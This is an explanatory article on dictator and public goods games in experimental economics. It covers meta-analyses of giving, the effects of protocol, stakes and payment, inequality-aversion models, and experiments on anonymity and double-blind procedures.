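# Dictator games and public goods games as measures of fairness and reputation effects

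## How the dictator game and the public goods game work

The dictator game and the public goods game are short experiments in which people decide what to do with money. In a dictator game, one person (the dictator) divides a sum with another (the recipient), who must accept the division. In a public goods game, each member of a group has some money and decides how much of it to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among the members, including those who paid nothing in. Economists use the word "endowment" for the money a player starts with.

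Early experimenters used both games to test the standard economic assumption that people care only about their own earnings. Psychologists, anthropologists and political scientists later used them to measure generosity and fairness. Much of the research is also about how generous people remain when nobody can see what they do, or when nobody can act on it afterwards.

### The ultimatum game and the removal of the veto

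The dictator game is an ultimatum game in which the responder cannot refuse the offer. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982. In an ultimatum game, a proposer offers to divide a sum p, keeping x and leaving y for a responder. If the responder accepts, each earns their share, and otherwise both earn nothing.

A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, because a little is better than nothing, and a proposer who expects this offers the smallest positive amount allowed. Other outcomes are equilibria in the weaker sense that neither player gains by changing plans alone. For example, if the responder plans to refuse anything below half, the proposer does best to offer half, and the responder loses nothing by planning this. Game theorists usually set such outcomes aside, because a selfish responder who actually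 faced a low offer would accept it.

Proposers in experiments offer far more than a single coin. In the 1982 experiment, the average offer was 37% of the sum, and 7 of 21 proposers offered half, according to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*. A week later, with experienced players, the average fell to 32% and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports a usual average of 40 to 50%. Responders almost always accept such offers but refuse nearly all offers well below 20%.

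Responders turn down low offers so often that, as Güth and Kocher note, a proposer earns most by offering either half or about 40%. A generous offer is therefore hard to interpret, because a selfish proposer who foresees the refusals makes much the same offer as one who believes in equal shares. If the responder cannot refuse, the selfish proposer no longer has a reason to give anything, but the fair-minded one still does.

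In *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) had 161 psychology students at Cornell University each divide $20 with an anonymous classmate who had no say. The student could either keep $18 and give the classmate $2, or split the money evenly. In all, 122 students (76%) chose the even split. The researchers took this as stronger evidence of fairness than offers in an ultimatum game, which proposers might make because they rightly fear refusal.

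The students knew that a random draw would pick eight pairs for real payment, although List (2007) calls this choice hypothetical in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*. The stakes were still low. Each student had about a one in twenty chance of being paid, so giving up $8 cost about 40 cents on average. The students also had only two options, so one who wanted to leave $5 had to leave either $2 or $10. This makes the 76% hard to compare with the results of the ultimatum game that the same researchers ran in British Columbia, where proposers could divide $10 in steps of 50 cents. Between 63% and 81% of them, depending on the class, offered an even split.

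Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, removed both limitations. They ran the ultimatum game and the dictator game side by side, with and without real payment, and let the players divide the money freely. According to Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, dictators sat in room A and recipients in room B, each pair played once, and the written instructions told them that $5 (in a further run, $10) had been "provisionally allocated" to the pair. With real payment, the two games produced significantly different divisions, so Forsythe and colleagues concluded that fairness alone could not explain ultimatum offers. Fairness, or something like it, still played a part, since 79% of dictators in the $10 game gave something. Dictators in later experiments have been similarly generous, giving an average of 28% of the endowment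 across 129 papers, according to a 2011 meta-analysis cited in Bergh and Wichardt's *Mine or Ours* (2022).

Experimenters had studied simple divisions of this kind before 1986. Güth and Kocher mention reward-allocation experiments from the 1970s in which participants shared fairly. Güth recalls that these may have prompted him to ask whether people would still share fairly if the other side could respond. Bolton and colleagues call the dictator game a one-person decision task, because nothing the recipient does affects the outcome, so it is not strictly a game.

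The blog post *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes the dictator game as a control condition for the ultimatum game. It treats the extra amount that proposers offer in the ultimatum game as the result of fear of refusal, and what dictators give as the part that fear doesn't explain. This comparison works only if removing the recipient's power to refuse changes nothing else, and the amount dictators give turns out to depend on details of procedure.

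Bolton and Zwick showed this in 1995 with a variant they called the impunity game. The first player chose between an even split of $4 and a split in their own favour, and the second player could refuse only their own share. In the last five of ten rounds, every first player took the larger share and every second player accepted. Only 30% of pairs ended that way in the matching ultimatum game. On this evidence, first players make fair offers in the ultimatum game almost entirely because they fear refusal, not out of generosity. However, Bolton and colleagues later found that dictators decide how much to give from the whole session's money, not game by game. The uneven splits in the impunity game still left the second player between $0.20 and $1.80. Over ten rounds, a first player who always took the larger share left $10 out of $40, which is close to the share that dictators usually give.

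### Payoffs in the public goods game

Suppose that a group has n members, that each starts with an endowment E, and that member i contributes g_i. The payoff of member i is then

payoff of i = E − g_i + m × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n)

The number m is the marginal per capita return, which is the amount each member, including the contributor, gets back for every unit in the pot. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) used four players, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, and many later experimenters chose similar values. These numbers give the following payoffs.

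| Contributions | Payoff of player A | Payoff of each other player |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 |
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | 32 |
| A contributes 0, the others 20 each | 44 | 24 |
| A contributes 20, the others 0 | 8 | 28 |

For each token A contributes, A gets back 0.4 and so loses 0.6, whatever the others do. The other three players also get 0.4 each, or 1.2 together. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing, and four selfish players end with 20 each, when they could have had 32 each if all had contributed everything. This is a social dilemma, in which each person gains by not cooperating although all do better if all cooperate. It arises whenever m is below 1, so that the contributor loses, and n times m is above 1, so that the group gains. With four players, m must lie between 0.25 and 1.

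Marwell and Ames built an early version of the public goods game with two "exchanges". Tokens in the individual exchange earned a fixed amount, typically a cent each, regardless of what anybody else did, while the group exchange was the public good. *Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993), a survey of the early experiments, describes a simpler form. Four students receive $5 each and put any part of it into an envelope, and the experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally. Economic theory predicts contributions of zero, and some sociologists and psychologists expected close to the full $20. Ledyard reports that groups usually contribute between $8 and $12. In repeated games, contributions tend to fall each round.

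Ledyard also counted at least twelve choices an experimenter makes in setting up this small game, including the size of the group, the form of the endowment, whether the players may talk, whether contributions are private or public, and whether the group plays once or ten times. For each of the twelve, at least one experimenter had found a significant effect on contributions.

Public goods players also differ from dictators in having to guess what other people will do. Under the payoff formula, any two members' earnings differ by the same amount as their contributions, and the smaller contributor earns more. A player who wants equal earnings therefore tries to match the others' contributions, and contributes nothing if he or she expects nothing from them. A contribution of zero can come from selfishness or from pessimism about the others. Fischbacher and colleagues separated the two by asking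 each player how much he or she would contribute at every possible average contribution of the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. A selfish player would enter zero for all 21 averages.

### What a gift is evidence of

In both games, a player who cares only about their own money gives nothing, so researchers attribute any giving to another motive. Many point to social preferences, meaning a concern for other people's payoffs, equality or fair treatment as well as one's own payoff. Bartoš and Levely (2023), in *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies*, write that researchers usually use the dictator game to measure altruism and the public goods game to measure cooperation. They add that inequality aversion (a dislike of unequal payoffs, whoever is ahead) and obedience to norms could produce the same choices.

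List points out that generous play in a strategic game contradicts a joint hypothesis, that people play their best strategies and care only about themselves, so either assumption could be false. The dictator game avoids most of this problem because dictators have no strategy to work out, but public goods players have to realize that contributing lowers their own earnings. The selfish choice is also the lowest possible contribution, so confused players can only err by giving too much, which looks like generosity.

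At least eight motives could lead a player to give.

| Motive | In the dictator game | In the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | The dictator values the recipient's gain | The contributor values the other members' gains |
| Equality | An even split closes the gap | Matching the others keeps earnings level |
| Norm following | One ought to share a windfall | One ought to do one's part |
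| Social image | The dictator dislikes looking greedy | The contributor dislikes looking like a free rider |
| Self-image | The dictator wants to think of himself or herself as decent | The contributor wants the same |
| Expected return | The experimenter may invite generous people back | Others may contribute more in later rounds |
| Pleasing the experimenter | The request to divide money hints that one should divide it | The group project hints that one should support it |
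| Misunderstanding | The dictator thinks the recipient can still respond | The contributor thinks contributing pays |

Even a pure altruist may behave differently in the two games, because the price of helping differs. A dictator gives up one dollar to give the recipient one dollar. In the public goods game above, a player gives up 0.6 tokens to give the others 1.2, so helping costs half as much. Someone who values a stranger's dollar at 60% of their own would give nothing in the dictator game but contribute all 20 tokens in the public goods game.

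Jiménez-Buedo (2026), in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, doubts that the size of a gift measures anything well defined. She observes that many researchers call it "generosity" without saying what generosity is, which in effect defines generosity as whatever dictators give. She sees less trouble with experiments that compare two versions of one game. If dictators give more when the experimenter adds a single cue and changes nothing else, the researcher can conclude that the cue caused the increase without settling what the gifts express. But a researcher who claims that one group is more generous than another also needs a definition of generosity.

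### Anonymity, observability, social image and reputation

To test whether people give in order to be seen giving, experimenters vary what others can find out. The dictator and recipient are normally anonymous to each other, but the experimenter can usually connect each choice with a person. Observability is a broader term for how much others can learn about both what a player did and who the player is, and they can learn one without the other. In Ledyard's envelope game, every member learns the total, so each can work out what the other three gave together, but only the experimenter knows who gave how much.

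The set-up of a game determines whether others can observe a player's choices, and two reasons a player might care about this are social image and reputation. Social image is what others think of a player, which the player may value even if those others can do nothing about it. Reputation is what others know of a player's past behaviour and can act on later. Bolton and colleagues describe both in the case of a dictator whom the experimenter can identify. The dictator may fear that a greedy choice will mean no invitations to future experiments, and so lost income, or may simply feel the stigma. Even a completely selfish dictator could fear losing income. A student about to leave town would not have that fear, but might still feel the stigma. Neither reason applies if nobody can ever trace the choice, although dictators who want to think well of themselves still have a reason to give.

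Experiments on reputation can also use a record of either the decider's past behaviour or the partner's, and the two kinds are easy to confuse. Kahneman and colleagues used the partner's record in a follow-up to their $20 division, which they announced only after the students had made their first choice. Each student was matched with two others, one who had split the $20 evenly and one who had kept $18. The student could split $10 evenly with the fair classmate or $12 evenly with the unfair one, so choosing the fair classmate cost $1. Overall, 74% of the class did so, including 88% of those who had split evenly themselves and 31% of those who had kept $18. In another class, where every student was actually paid, 26 of 32 made the same choice.

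These students responded to a partner's past behavior. They did not know a second stage was coming, so they could not have been generous in the first stage to earn the reward. To study whether players care about their own reputation, an experimenter has to tell them before they choose that somebody will learn of their choice and can respond to it.

In a repeated public goods game with visible contributions, a player both reacts to what the others did last round and influences what they will do next. With a return of 0.4, a player loses 0.6 on each token contributed. Even a selfish player therefore profits from contributing a token if the other three respond with more than 1.5 extra tokens between them in later rounds. Fischbacher and colleagues ruled out this motive by having their groups play only once and telling them so. An experimenter can instead keep the repetition and either show players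 their partners' records while hiding the players' own choices, or publish the players' choices while telling them nothing about their partners.

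## What people give in the standard dictator game

To measure the effect of hiding or publishing dictators' choices, researchers need to know what dictators give in the standard game. The usual reference is Engel's (2011) meta-analysis, *Dictator games*, which combined the results of 616 treatments from earlier experiments. Each treatment was one version of the game with its own participants. On average, dictators gave 28.35% of the endowment. Of the individual dictators, 36% gave nothing, 17% split the money equally, 5% gave everything and the other 42% gave some other amount.

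Average gifts also vary between studies, and Engel attributed 97% of that variance to differences between the studies themselves and only 3% to chance in who took part. The 28% is therefore an average over very different procedures and populations, and any one experiment may produce a different average.

### How circumstances change the gift

To explain these differences, Engel ran a meta-regression, which estimates how much each feature of an experiment changes the average gift when the other features stay the same. It covered the 445 treatments for which he had both the average gift and its standard error, which measures how precise the average is. The standard error is the standard deviation (spread) of individual gifts divided by the square root of the number of dictators. The regression gives more weight to more precise results, so wrong standard errors lead to wrong weights.

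Grech, Nax and Soos (2022) checked Engel's data against the original papers in *Incentivization matters* and corrected 286 standard errors and 10 averages. Most often, Engel had entered the standard deviation as the standard error. For a study with 100 dictators, this makes the standard error ten times too large. In other cases he had not converted dollars into shares of the endowment, and a few errors came from the original papers. In the corrected data, larger samples have smaller standard errors, as one would expect, but Engel's version did not show this pattern.

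The table gives some of the estimates before and after the correction, in percentage points of the endowment.

| Feature | Engel's estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator earned the money | −17.4 | −17.2 |
| The recipient earned the money | +12.8 | +12.7 |
| The recipient is in need | +8.6 | +13.4 |
| There are several recipients | +14.8 | +11.1 |
| The dictator is a student | −10.4 | −11.9 |
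| The dictator's identity is public | +4.2 (not significant) | +5.0 |
| Each extra dollar that the recipient gets per dollar given | +2.6 (marginal) | +2.0 (marginal) |

Most of Engel's results hold in the corrected data. The main exception is the effect of the dictator's identity, which is significant only after the correction. Zhang and Ortmann had separately disputed in 2014 how Engel coded games in which dictators can also take money.

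The largest effects in the table concern who has a claim to the money. Dictators keep much more of what they earned themselves, and give much more of what the recipient earned. The $10 can be divided in the same ways whoever earned it, so a dictator who cared only about the final amounts would give the same in both cases. The price of giving seems to matter much less. If the experimenter doubles each gift, giving the recipient a dollar costs the dictator 50 cents, yet the estimated gift rises by only 2 points.

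### Three procedures under one name

That small price effect is partly a result of mixing different procedures. Grech and colleagues found that Engel had not distinguished between the three protocols researchers had used. In the standard protocol, half of the participants are dictators and the other half do nothing. In the interactive protocol, every participant is both dictator and recipient, and so earns what they keep plus what somebody else gives. Under role uncertainty, everyone chooses as a dictator, and a random draw then determines whose choices count. Of the 107 studies in the corrected regression, 94 used the standard protocol, five the interactive one and six role uncertainty. Grech and colleagues could not classify the other two.

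In the interactive protocol, all participants end up with the same amount if they all keep their endowments, so a person who wants equal earnings has no reason to give. If the experimenter multiplies the gifts, everyone does better when everyone gives, much as in a public goods game. Giving should therefore depend more on the multiplier than in other protocols, and it does. In the regression, the difference between interactive and standard giving is −13.8 points plus 8.3 points for each unit of the multiplier. Interactive dictators thus give about 5.5 points less than standard ones when a dollar given is a dollar received, and about 3 points more when the experimenter doubles it. Once the regression allows for this, the multiplier has no significant effect in the other protocols.

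Role uncertainty lowers giving by about 5 points, although this estimate is only marginally significant. The effect is also harder to explain, because a participant's choice matters only if the draw makes them the dictator, and the decision is then the same as in the standard game.

Researchers who use different protocols for different groups can mistake the effect of the protocol for a difference between the groups. Grech and colleagues cite as an example a 2015 comparison by Fisman and colleagues, in which members of an American elite played the interactive version and other Americans played the standard one.

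### Gender, stakes and small samples

Women give slightly more than men. Economists who collected the raw data from 53 papers, covering 15,016 dictators, found a gap of 4 percentage points. The gap was 2.3 points when the recipient was another participant and 10.9 points when it was a charity. Engel's earlier estimate, from published results alone, was 5.8 points. *Gender and other moderators of giving in the dictator game* (2022), a meta-analysis of 136 experimental conditions, also reports that women give significantly more, even after adjusting for other features of the experiments. The gap may also depend on the protocol. In a representative American sample described by Grech and colleagues, women gave more than men in the interactive game but less in the standard one.

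Most single experiments are too small to detect a gap of 2.3 points between men and women. The median standard study had 130 dictators, which gives it a 9% chance of finding a significant difference if the true gap is that size. An 80% chance would require about 3,200 dictators. With 130 dictators, half of them women, and the usual spread of gifts, a gap has to reach about 8 points to be significant, more than three times the estimated true gap. A reader who sees only the significant results will therefore greatly overestimate how much men and women differ.

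The effect of stakes is also small. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 31 studies, with 3,233 participants, that varied the amount of money. Dictators gave a smaller share of larger sums, by 0.14 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is about 23 percentage points, as in the gender data, this is a drop of about 3 points. Ultimatum offers hardly changed (0.02 standard deviations). Larney and colleagues had expected them to fall too, but by less than dictator offers, since a proposer with more money at stake loses more if the offer is refused. The drop in dictator games was larger in studies that compared very different sums, so the result for $5 and $10 games may not hold for $1,000.

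### Real and hypothetical money

People might be more generous with imaginary money because giving it away costs them nothing. In Engel's regression, payment made almost no difference, but Grech and colleagues found an effect after they corrected the data and separated the payment protocols. In one version of their regression, dictators gave 8.2 points less when the experimenter paid out every choice than when there was no payment. Paying out a random selection of choices lowered gifts by an estimated 5.5 points, but this effect was not significant.

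Direct comparisons of real and hypothetical payments had given mixed results, so Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, ran a large one online. They asked 1,195 people in Britain to divide £1 with a stranger before knowing whether they would be the giver or the recipient. One group received real money, a second knew that one in ten of them would, and a third made a hypothetical choice. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they gave. Across all three, participants gave about 42% of the money, more than 60% split it equally, and only about 10% kept everything. Answers in the hypothetical group were the least scattered, with more at or near the equal split, although the researchers had expected careless, scattered answers from that group.

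The researchers then repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 people. This time, participants with real money were more selfish than the other two groups. Those with a one in ten chance of payment still behaved much like the hypothetical group, perhaps because a tenth of £5 is only 50p. A small or unlikely payment may therefore have little more effect than no payment. This is a problem for cheap online experiments and for older ones such as Kahneman and colleagues' study, in which each student had about a one in twenty chance of being paid.

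Participants may also misunderstand the word "hypothetical". In a further experiment with 299 people, only about 30% of those who read that payments were hypothetical, and 10% of those asked to imagine the situation, understood that they would receive nothing from the game. Telling participants outright that they would earn no real money removed most of the confusion. Gifts depended more on whether people believed they might be paid than on which instructions they had read, so some earlier comparisons of real and hypothetical money may have compared two groups who both expected payment.

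### Inequality aversion

Economists have two main ways of inferring preferences from gifts. One is to assume a formula for what people want and see which numbers fit. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed the best-known formula, which describes people who dislike inequality. For two players, it is

utility of i = x_i − α × max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β × max(x_i − x_j, 0)

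Here x_i is the player's own money and x_j is the other player's. The weight on being behind is α, and the weight on being ahead is β. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β lies between 0 and 1 and that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

Suppose that a dictator has $10 and gives g dollars. As long as g is at most 5, the dictator keeps 10 − g and is ahead by 10 − 2g. The utility is then

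10 − g − β × (10 − 2g) = 10 × (1 − β) + (2β − 1) × g

Each dollar given costs the dictator a dollar but reduces the gap by two, so it changes utility by 2β − 1. If β is above 0.5, giving raises the dictator's utility until both players have $5. If β is below 0.5, giving lowers it, so the dictator gives nothing. Giving more than $5 would leave the dictator with less money and open a new gap, so nobody gives more than half. The table shows this for two dictators.

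| Gift | Utility if β = 0.25 | Utility if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| $2 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| $5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The formula explains gifts of nothing and of half, but not a gift of $2. Only a dictator whose β is exactly 0.5 might give $2, and that dictator would be just as happy giving any other amount from nothing to $5. The formula also can't explain the 5% who give everything. To fit the results of ultimatum games, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 60% of people have a β of 0 or 0.25 and that 40% have a β of 0.6. In a dictator game, 60% would then give nothing and 40% would split equally, for an average gift of 20%. In Engel's data, these shares are 36% and 17%, and the average gift is higher.

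Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged that dictator experiments point to a sizeable group of people whose dislike of being ahead is not proportional to the gap. For example, if the loss from being ahead is 0.05 times the square of the gap, the first dollars given reduce the loss much more than later ones do, and the best gift out of $10 is $2.50. Other economists keep the proportional formula but explain the equal split as an attempt to look fair.

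*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 144 estimates from 40 articles and found a mean β of 0.331. A dictator with this β would keep everything. But the mean is a poor guide to average giving, because under the formula the average gift depends only on how many people have a β above 0.5.

### Do dictators have consistent preferences?

The other way of inferring preferences does not assume a formula. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked whether any sensible preference could explain a person's choices. GARP is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, a consistency rule that economists normally apply to shoppers. A shopper who buys one basket when another is affordable should not later buy the second when the first would cost less. Andreoni and Miller treated the dictator's money and the recipient's money as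 two goods and varied their prices.

Their 176 economics students divided tokens in eight situations, or eleven in the last session. Each token was worth one to four points to the student who kept it, or one to four points to the recipient if the student passed it on. Each point was worth 10 cents. The experimenter then picked one decision at random and carried it out with another student as the recipient. In the table, the price of giving is the number of points the dictator gives up for each point the recipient gets. Only the 34 students in the last session faced the prices 0.25 and 4.

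| Tokens | Points per token kept | Points per token passed | Price of giving | Average share of tokens passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 37% |
| 40 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 32% |
| 60 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 32% |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 24% |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 21% |
| 40 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 20% |
| 40 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9% |

Suppose a student counts more money for either person as an improvement but chooses inconsistently. When the price is 3, he passes 36 of his 40 tokens, which leaves 12 points for himself and 36 for the recipient. He could have had 84 for himself and 12 for the recipient, which is better than 36 and 12, so he must prefer 12 and 36 to 36 and 12. When the price is 0.33, he passes only 4 tokens, which leaves 36 points for himself and 12 for the recipient. He could have had 12 for himself and 84 for the recipient, which is better than 12 and 36, so he must now prefer 36 and 12 to 12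 and 36, which contradicts his first choice.

Only 18 of the 176 students made inconsistent choices, and for all but three a tiny change in the choices or the budgets would have removed the inconsistency. The test was also reasonably hard to pass by chance. Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 people choosing at random, and 78% of them were inconsistent in the eight situations and 95% in the eleven.

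Many of the 176 students also followed a simple rule exactly: 40 (23%) always kept everything, 25 (14%) always made the two payoffs equal, and 11 (6%) always gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them, which maximizes the total payoff. Andreoni and Miller assigned the others to the rule closest to their choices. In all, 47.2% were mainly selfish, 30.4% mainly wanted equal payoffs and 22.4% mainly wanted the largest total. In *Social Preferences*, a wider review of the evidence, Fehr and Charness (2025) also conclude that purely selfish people are a minority.

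Varying the price separates people who would behave alike in an ordinary dictator game. Of the 11 students who maximized the total, six kept everything when the price was 1, as a selfish student would. But with 40 tokens and a price of 0.33, they passed all 40, while a selfish student passed none and a student who wanted equal payoffs passed 10. At a price of 3, a student who wanted equal payoffs had to pass 30, and the other two types passed none.

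The shares of the three types probably depend on the protocol. Andreoni and Miller used the interactive one, in which giving responds more to the price. Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2011), in *Impure Altruism in Dictators' Giving*, ran a similar experiment with 57 dictators in the standard protocol and 62 in the interactive one. They found no significant differences and pooled the two groups, but the averages differ in the direction Grech and colleagues would predict. Interactive dictators passed more tokens in all eight situations where giving was cheap (a price below 1) and fewer in all seven where it was expensive. Andreoni and Miller may therefore have found more people who maximize the total than they would have in the standard protocol.

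Andreoni and Miller also tested whether people dislike being behind. In the last session, they fixed the division of tokens and let each of the 34 students choose what a token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. In one case the student had 10 tokens and the other person 130. Choosing a lower value cost both people money but narrowed the gap between them. Eight students (about 23%) lowered the value at least once, mostly when they were behind, and only one ever chose zero.

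This is hard to reconcile with the inequality aversion formula. If a token is worth v cents, the student's utility is v × (10 − 120α), so anyone with an α above about 0.08 should choose zero. Fehr and Schmidt had assumed that 70% of people have an α of at least 0.5, numbers they chose to explain why people refuse low offers in ultimatum games. People may refuse such offers to punish the proposer, but here there was nobody to punish because the experimenter had set the division.

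Dictators can pass the consistency test without caring only about the final amounts. Korenok and colleagues also varied how much money recipients had before the dictator's decision. Suppose a dictator with $10 gives $5 to a recipient who has nothing. If they instead start with $9 and $1, a dictator who cares only about the final amounts will give $4, which again leaves each with $5. A dictator who also enjoys giving will give more than $4. Preferences over the final amounts alone could explain the choices of only 40% of the 119 dictators, and adding a taste for giving raised this to 66%. A more flexible preference always fits at least as many people, so part of this increase would have occurred even if dictators had no such taste.

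## Hiding the choice from the experimenter

Some dictators may give only because the experimenter can see what they do. To find out how much this matters, economists use a double-blind procedure, in which not even the experimenter can link a choice to a person. In medicine, the term usually means that neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug.

### Cash, blank slips and unmarked envelopes

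Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues designed the best-known version in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1991), which became a journal article in 1994. In each of three sessions, 15 people sat in room A and 14 in room B, and everyone received $5 for coming. One volunteer in room A earned another $10 as the monitor. The other 14 people in room A were the dictators, and those in room B were the recipients.

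The experimenters put 14 unmarked envelopes in a box. Twelve each held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two each held 20 blank slips. The monitor called the dictators to the back of the room one at a time and handed each an envelope, which the dictator opened inside a large cardboard box. Dictators with money left ten items in the envelope, in any mixture of bills and slips, and pocketed the rest. To give $2, for example, a dictator left two bills and eight slips. Those with only slips left ten of them. Each dictator then sealed the envelope, dropped it into a return box and was free to go. The monitor took the box to room B, opened the envelopes one by one, wrote the contents on a sheet without names, and gave each recipient the contents of one envelope.

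The slips made all the returned envelopes equally thick, so nobody could feel which ones held money. The two envelopes without money protected dictators in case everyone kept everything, because any one person could have been among the two who never had money to give. Without those two, 14 returned envelopes full of paper would have shown that every dictator had given nothing.

Of the 36 dictators who had money, two-thirds gave nothing and another sixth gave $1. Only four gave $3 or more, including two who split the money equally and one who gave $9. The instructions had used gifts of $2 and $9 as examples. By these figures, the average gift was roughly $1, or 10% of the endowment, compared with the 28% that Engel found across many studies. In the $10 game of Forsythe and colleagues, where the experimenter could see the choices, only 21% of dictators gave nothing.

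Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people share mainly because of what others may think of them or do in response. They considered the proportion who gave $3 or more, 11%, close to the right measure of fairness as a pure preference. They also predicted that anonymous gifts that not even family or close friends know about would be rare.

Gifts were also small in a version of their own experiments where the experimenters could see the choices. Dictators in this version earned their role by doing well in a quiz, then played a "seller" who named a price that the "buyer" had to pay. Only 4% of them gave $4, and none gave $5. Their gifts were not significantly different from those in the double-blind game (p = 0.09). Earning the role and framing the game as a sale together thus reduced gifts nearly as much as secrecy did.

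### Removing the secrecy in steps

The double-blind game differed from the ordinary one in many ways, including the monitor, the handling of cash and the wording of the instructions. So in 1996 Hoffman, McCabe and Smith ran a series of games that removed the secrecy step by step. EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games*, a page in an online economics handbook, describes the four versions.

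| Version | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Double-blind 1 | The original procedure, with a paid monitor and two envelopes without money |
| Double-blind 2 | No paid monitor, and money in every envelope |
| Single-blind 1 | As in double-blind 2, but the experimenter opens each dictator's envelope at a desk, out of sight of the others, and records the choice |
| Single-blind 2 | The dictator writes the choice on a form, and the experimenter reads it, pays the dictator and fills the recipient's envelope |

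In double-blind 2, the experimenter could trace the choices only if every dictator kept everything. In both single-blind versions, the experimenter knew exactly who gave what. The only difference between them was that in the second, the dictator had to collect the money from the experimenter in person.

The researchers predicted that gifts would grow at every step, including the last. Their theory was about "social distance", which they defined as how much reciprocity people believe there is in an interaction. People bring habits into the laboratory from everyday life, where others remember what they did, and dealing directly with the experimenter may bring out those habits more strongly.

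Gifts increased in the predicted order, but most differences between individual versions were not significant. The series therefore supports a general trend without showing which part of the procedure matters. In particular, the researchers could not show that the monitor and the envelopes without money affected gifts. They had compared the two double-blind versions in their 1994 article and found no significant difference.

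Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002) noted in *Hardnose the Dictator* that about 40% of dictators still shared in the anonymous game. They suspected this was partly because of where the money came from, so they had dictators earn it first. When dictators had earned a large sum and chose in secret, 97% kept everything, according to Buchanan (2017) in *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera*.

This is about as close as dictators have come to the selfish prediction, but it doesn't show that the usual gifts come from a wish to look good, because Engel's estimates show that dictators keep much more of earned money in ordinary games too. Someone who keeps all of their earnings may be following a common idea of fairness, that people are entitled to what they have worked for, and might well share a windfall even in secret.

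### Experiments in which secrecy made little difference

Bolton and colleagues tested secrecy more directly, by running a similar game with and without it, using very similar written directions. In the ordinary version, dictators chose one of six cards, each with a different division of $10, and the experimenter paid them accordingly. In the secret version, they divided the cash themselves, put the recipient's share in a small unmarked box, dropped the box into a common bin and left without reporting their choice. Dictators gave no less in the secret version. They gave slightly more, contrary to the prediction (one-sided p = 0.77).

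Bolton and colleagues ran this test because dictators had already given little in their ordinary version, where the experimenter could see the choices. In that version, 56% of 27 dictators gave nothing, which is much closer to the double-blind result than to that of Forsythe and colleagues. Bolton and colleagues suggested that results differ between studies mainly because the written instructions present the game in different contexts. For example, the phrase "provisionally allocated" in Forsythe and colleagues' instructions could imply that the money belonged to both players.

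Gifts can also be large when choices are secret. In *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games* (Bohnet and Frey, 1999), economics students at the University of Zurich divided 13 Swiss francs, worth about $10. Neither the other students nor the experimenters could observe the choices, much as in double-blind 2. Only 28% of the 39 dictators gave nothing, and the average gift was 26% of the money.

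| Study | Could the experimenter trace the choice? | Gave nothing | Gave half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forsythe and colleagues | Yes | 21% | About 20% |
| Bolton and colleagues, ordinary version | Yes | 56% | 15% |
| Hoffman and colleagues, original double-blind | No | 67% | 6% |
| Bohnet and Frey | No | 28% | 25% |

The share of participants who gave nothing differs by 35 percentage points between the two studies with traceable choices, and by 39 points between the two with secret choices. Other features of an experiment can therefore matter at least as much as secrecy. The comparison is rough because the participants also differed. Bohnet and Frey recruited their students in class, with both players in the same room, so they expected them to be slightly more generous than Hoffman's participants.

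Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2012), in *Big experimenter is watching you! Anonymity and prosocial behavior in the laboratory*, argued that earlier results were mixed because the methods differed so much. They developed a procedure that changed only anonymity, and changed it in the same way, in three of the games researchers most often use to study social preferences. They found no significant effect in any of them. Engel's pooled estimates also suggest that being identified has a modest effect, with gifts only 4 to 5 points larger when the dictator's identity is public.

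### Hiding the game from the recipient

Even when the dictator's name is hidden, a recipient who gets nothing in an ordinary dictator game knows that somebody chose to give nothing. Winking (2014), in *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game*, points out that this is rare in everyday life, where people can usually keep something for themselves without anyone knowing that they had it to share.

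Winking recruited dictators on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave each $1 to divide in steps of 5 cents. He excluded those who misunderstood the rules or had taken part before, which left 383 in four groups. The groups differed only in what the recipient would find out. Where the rules kept the game secret, the recipient received any gift as an unexplained bonus, or just the usual fee if there was no gift.

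| The recipient learns of the game | Dictators | Gave nothing | Gave 5 cents | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always (the ordinary game) | 98 | 48% | 5% | 19.3 cents |
| Never | 98 | 56% | 5% | 13.5 cents |
| Only if the gift is zero | 94 | 32% | 15% | 19.3 cents |
| Only if the gift is above zero | 93 | 53% | 1% | 18.3 cents |

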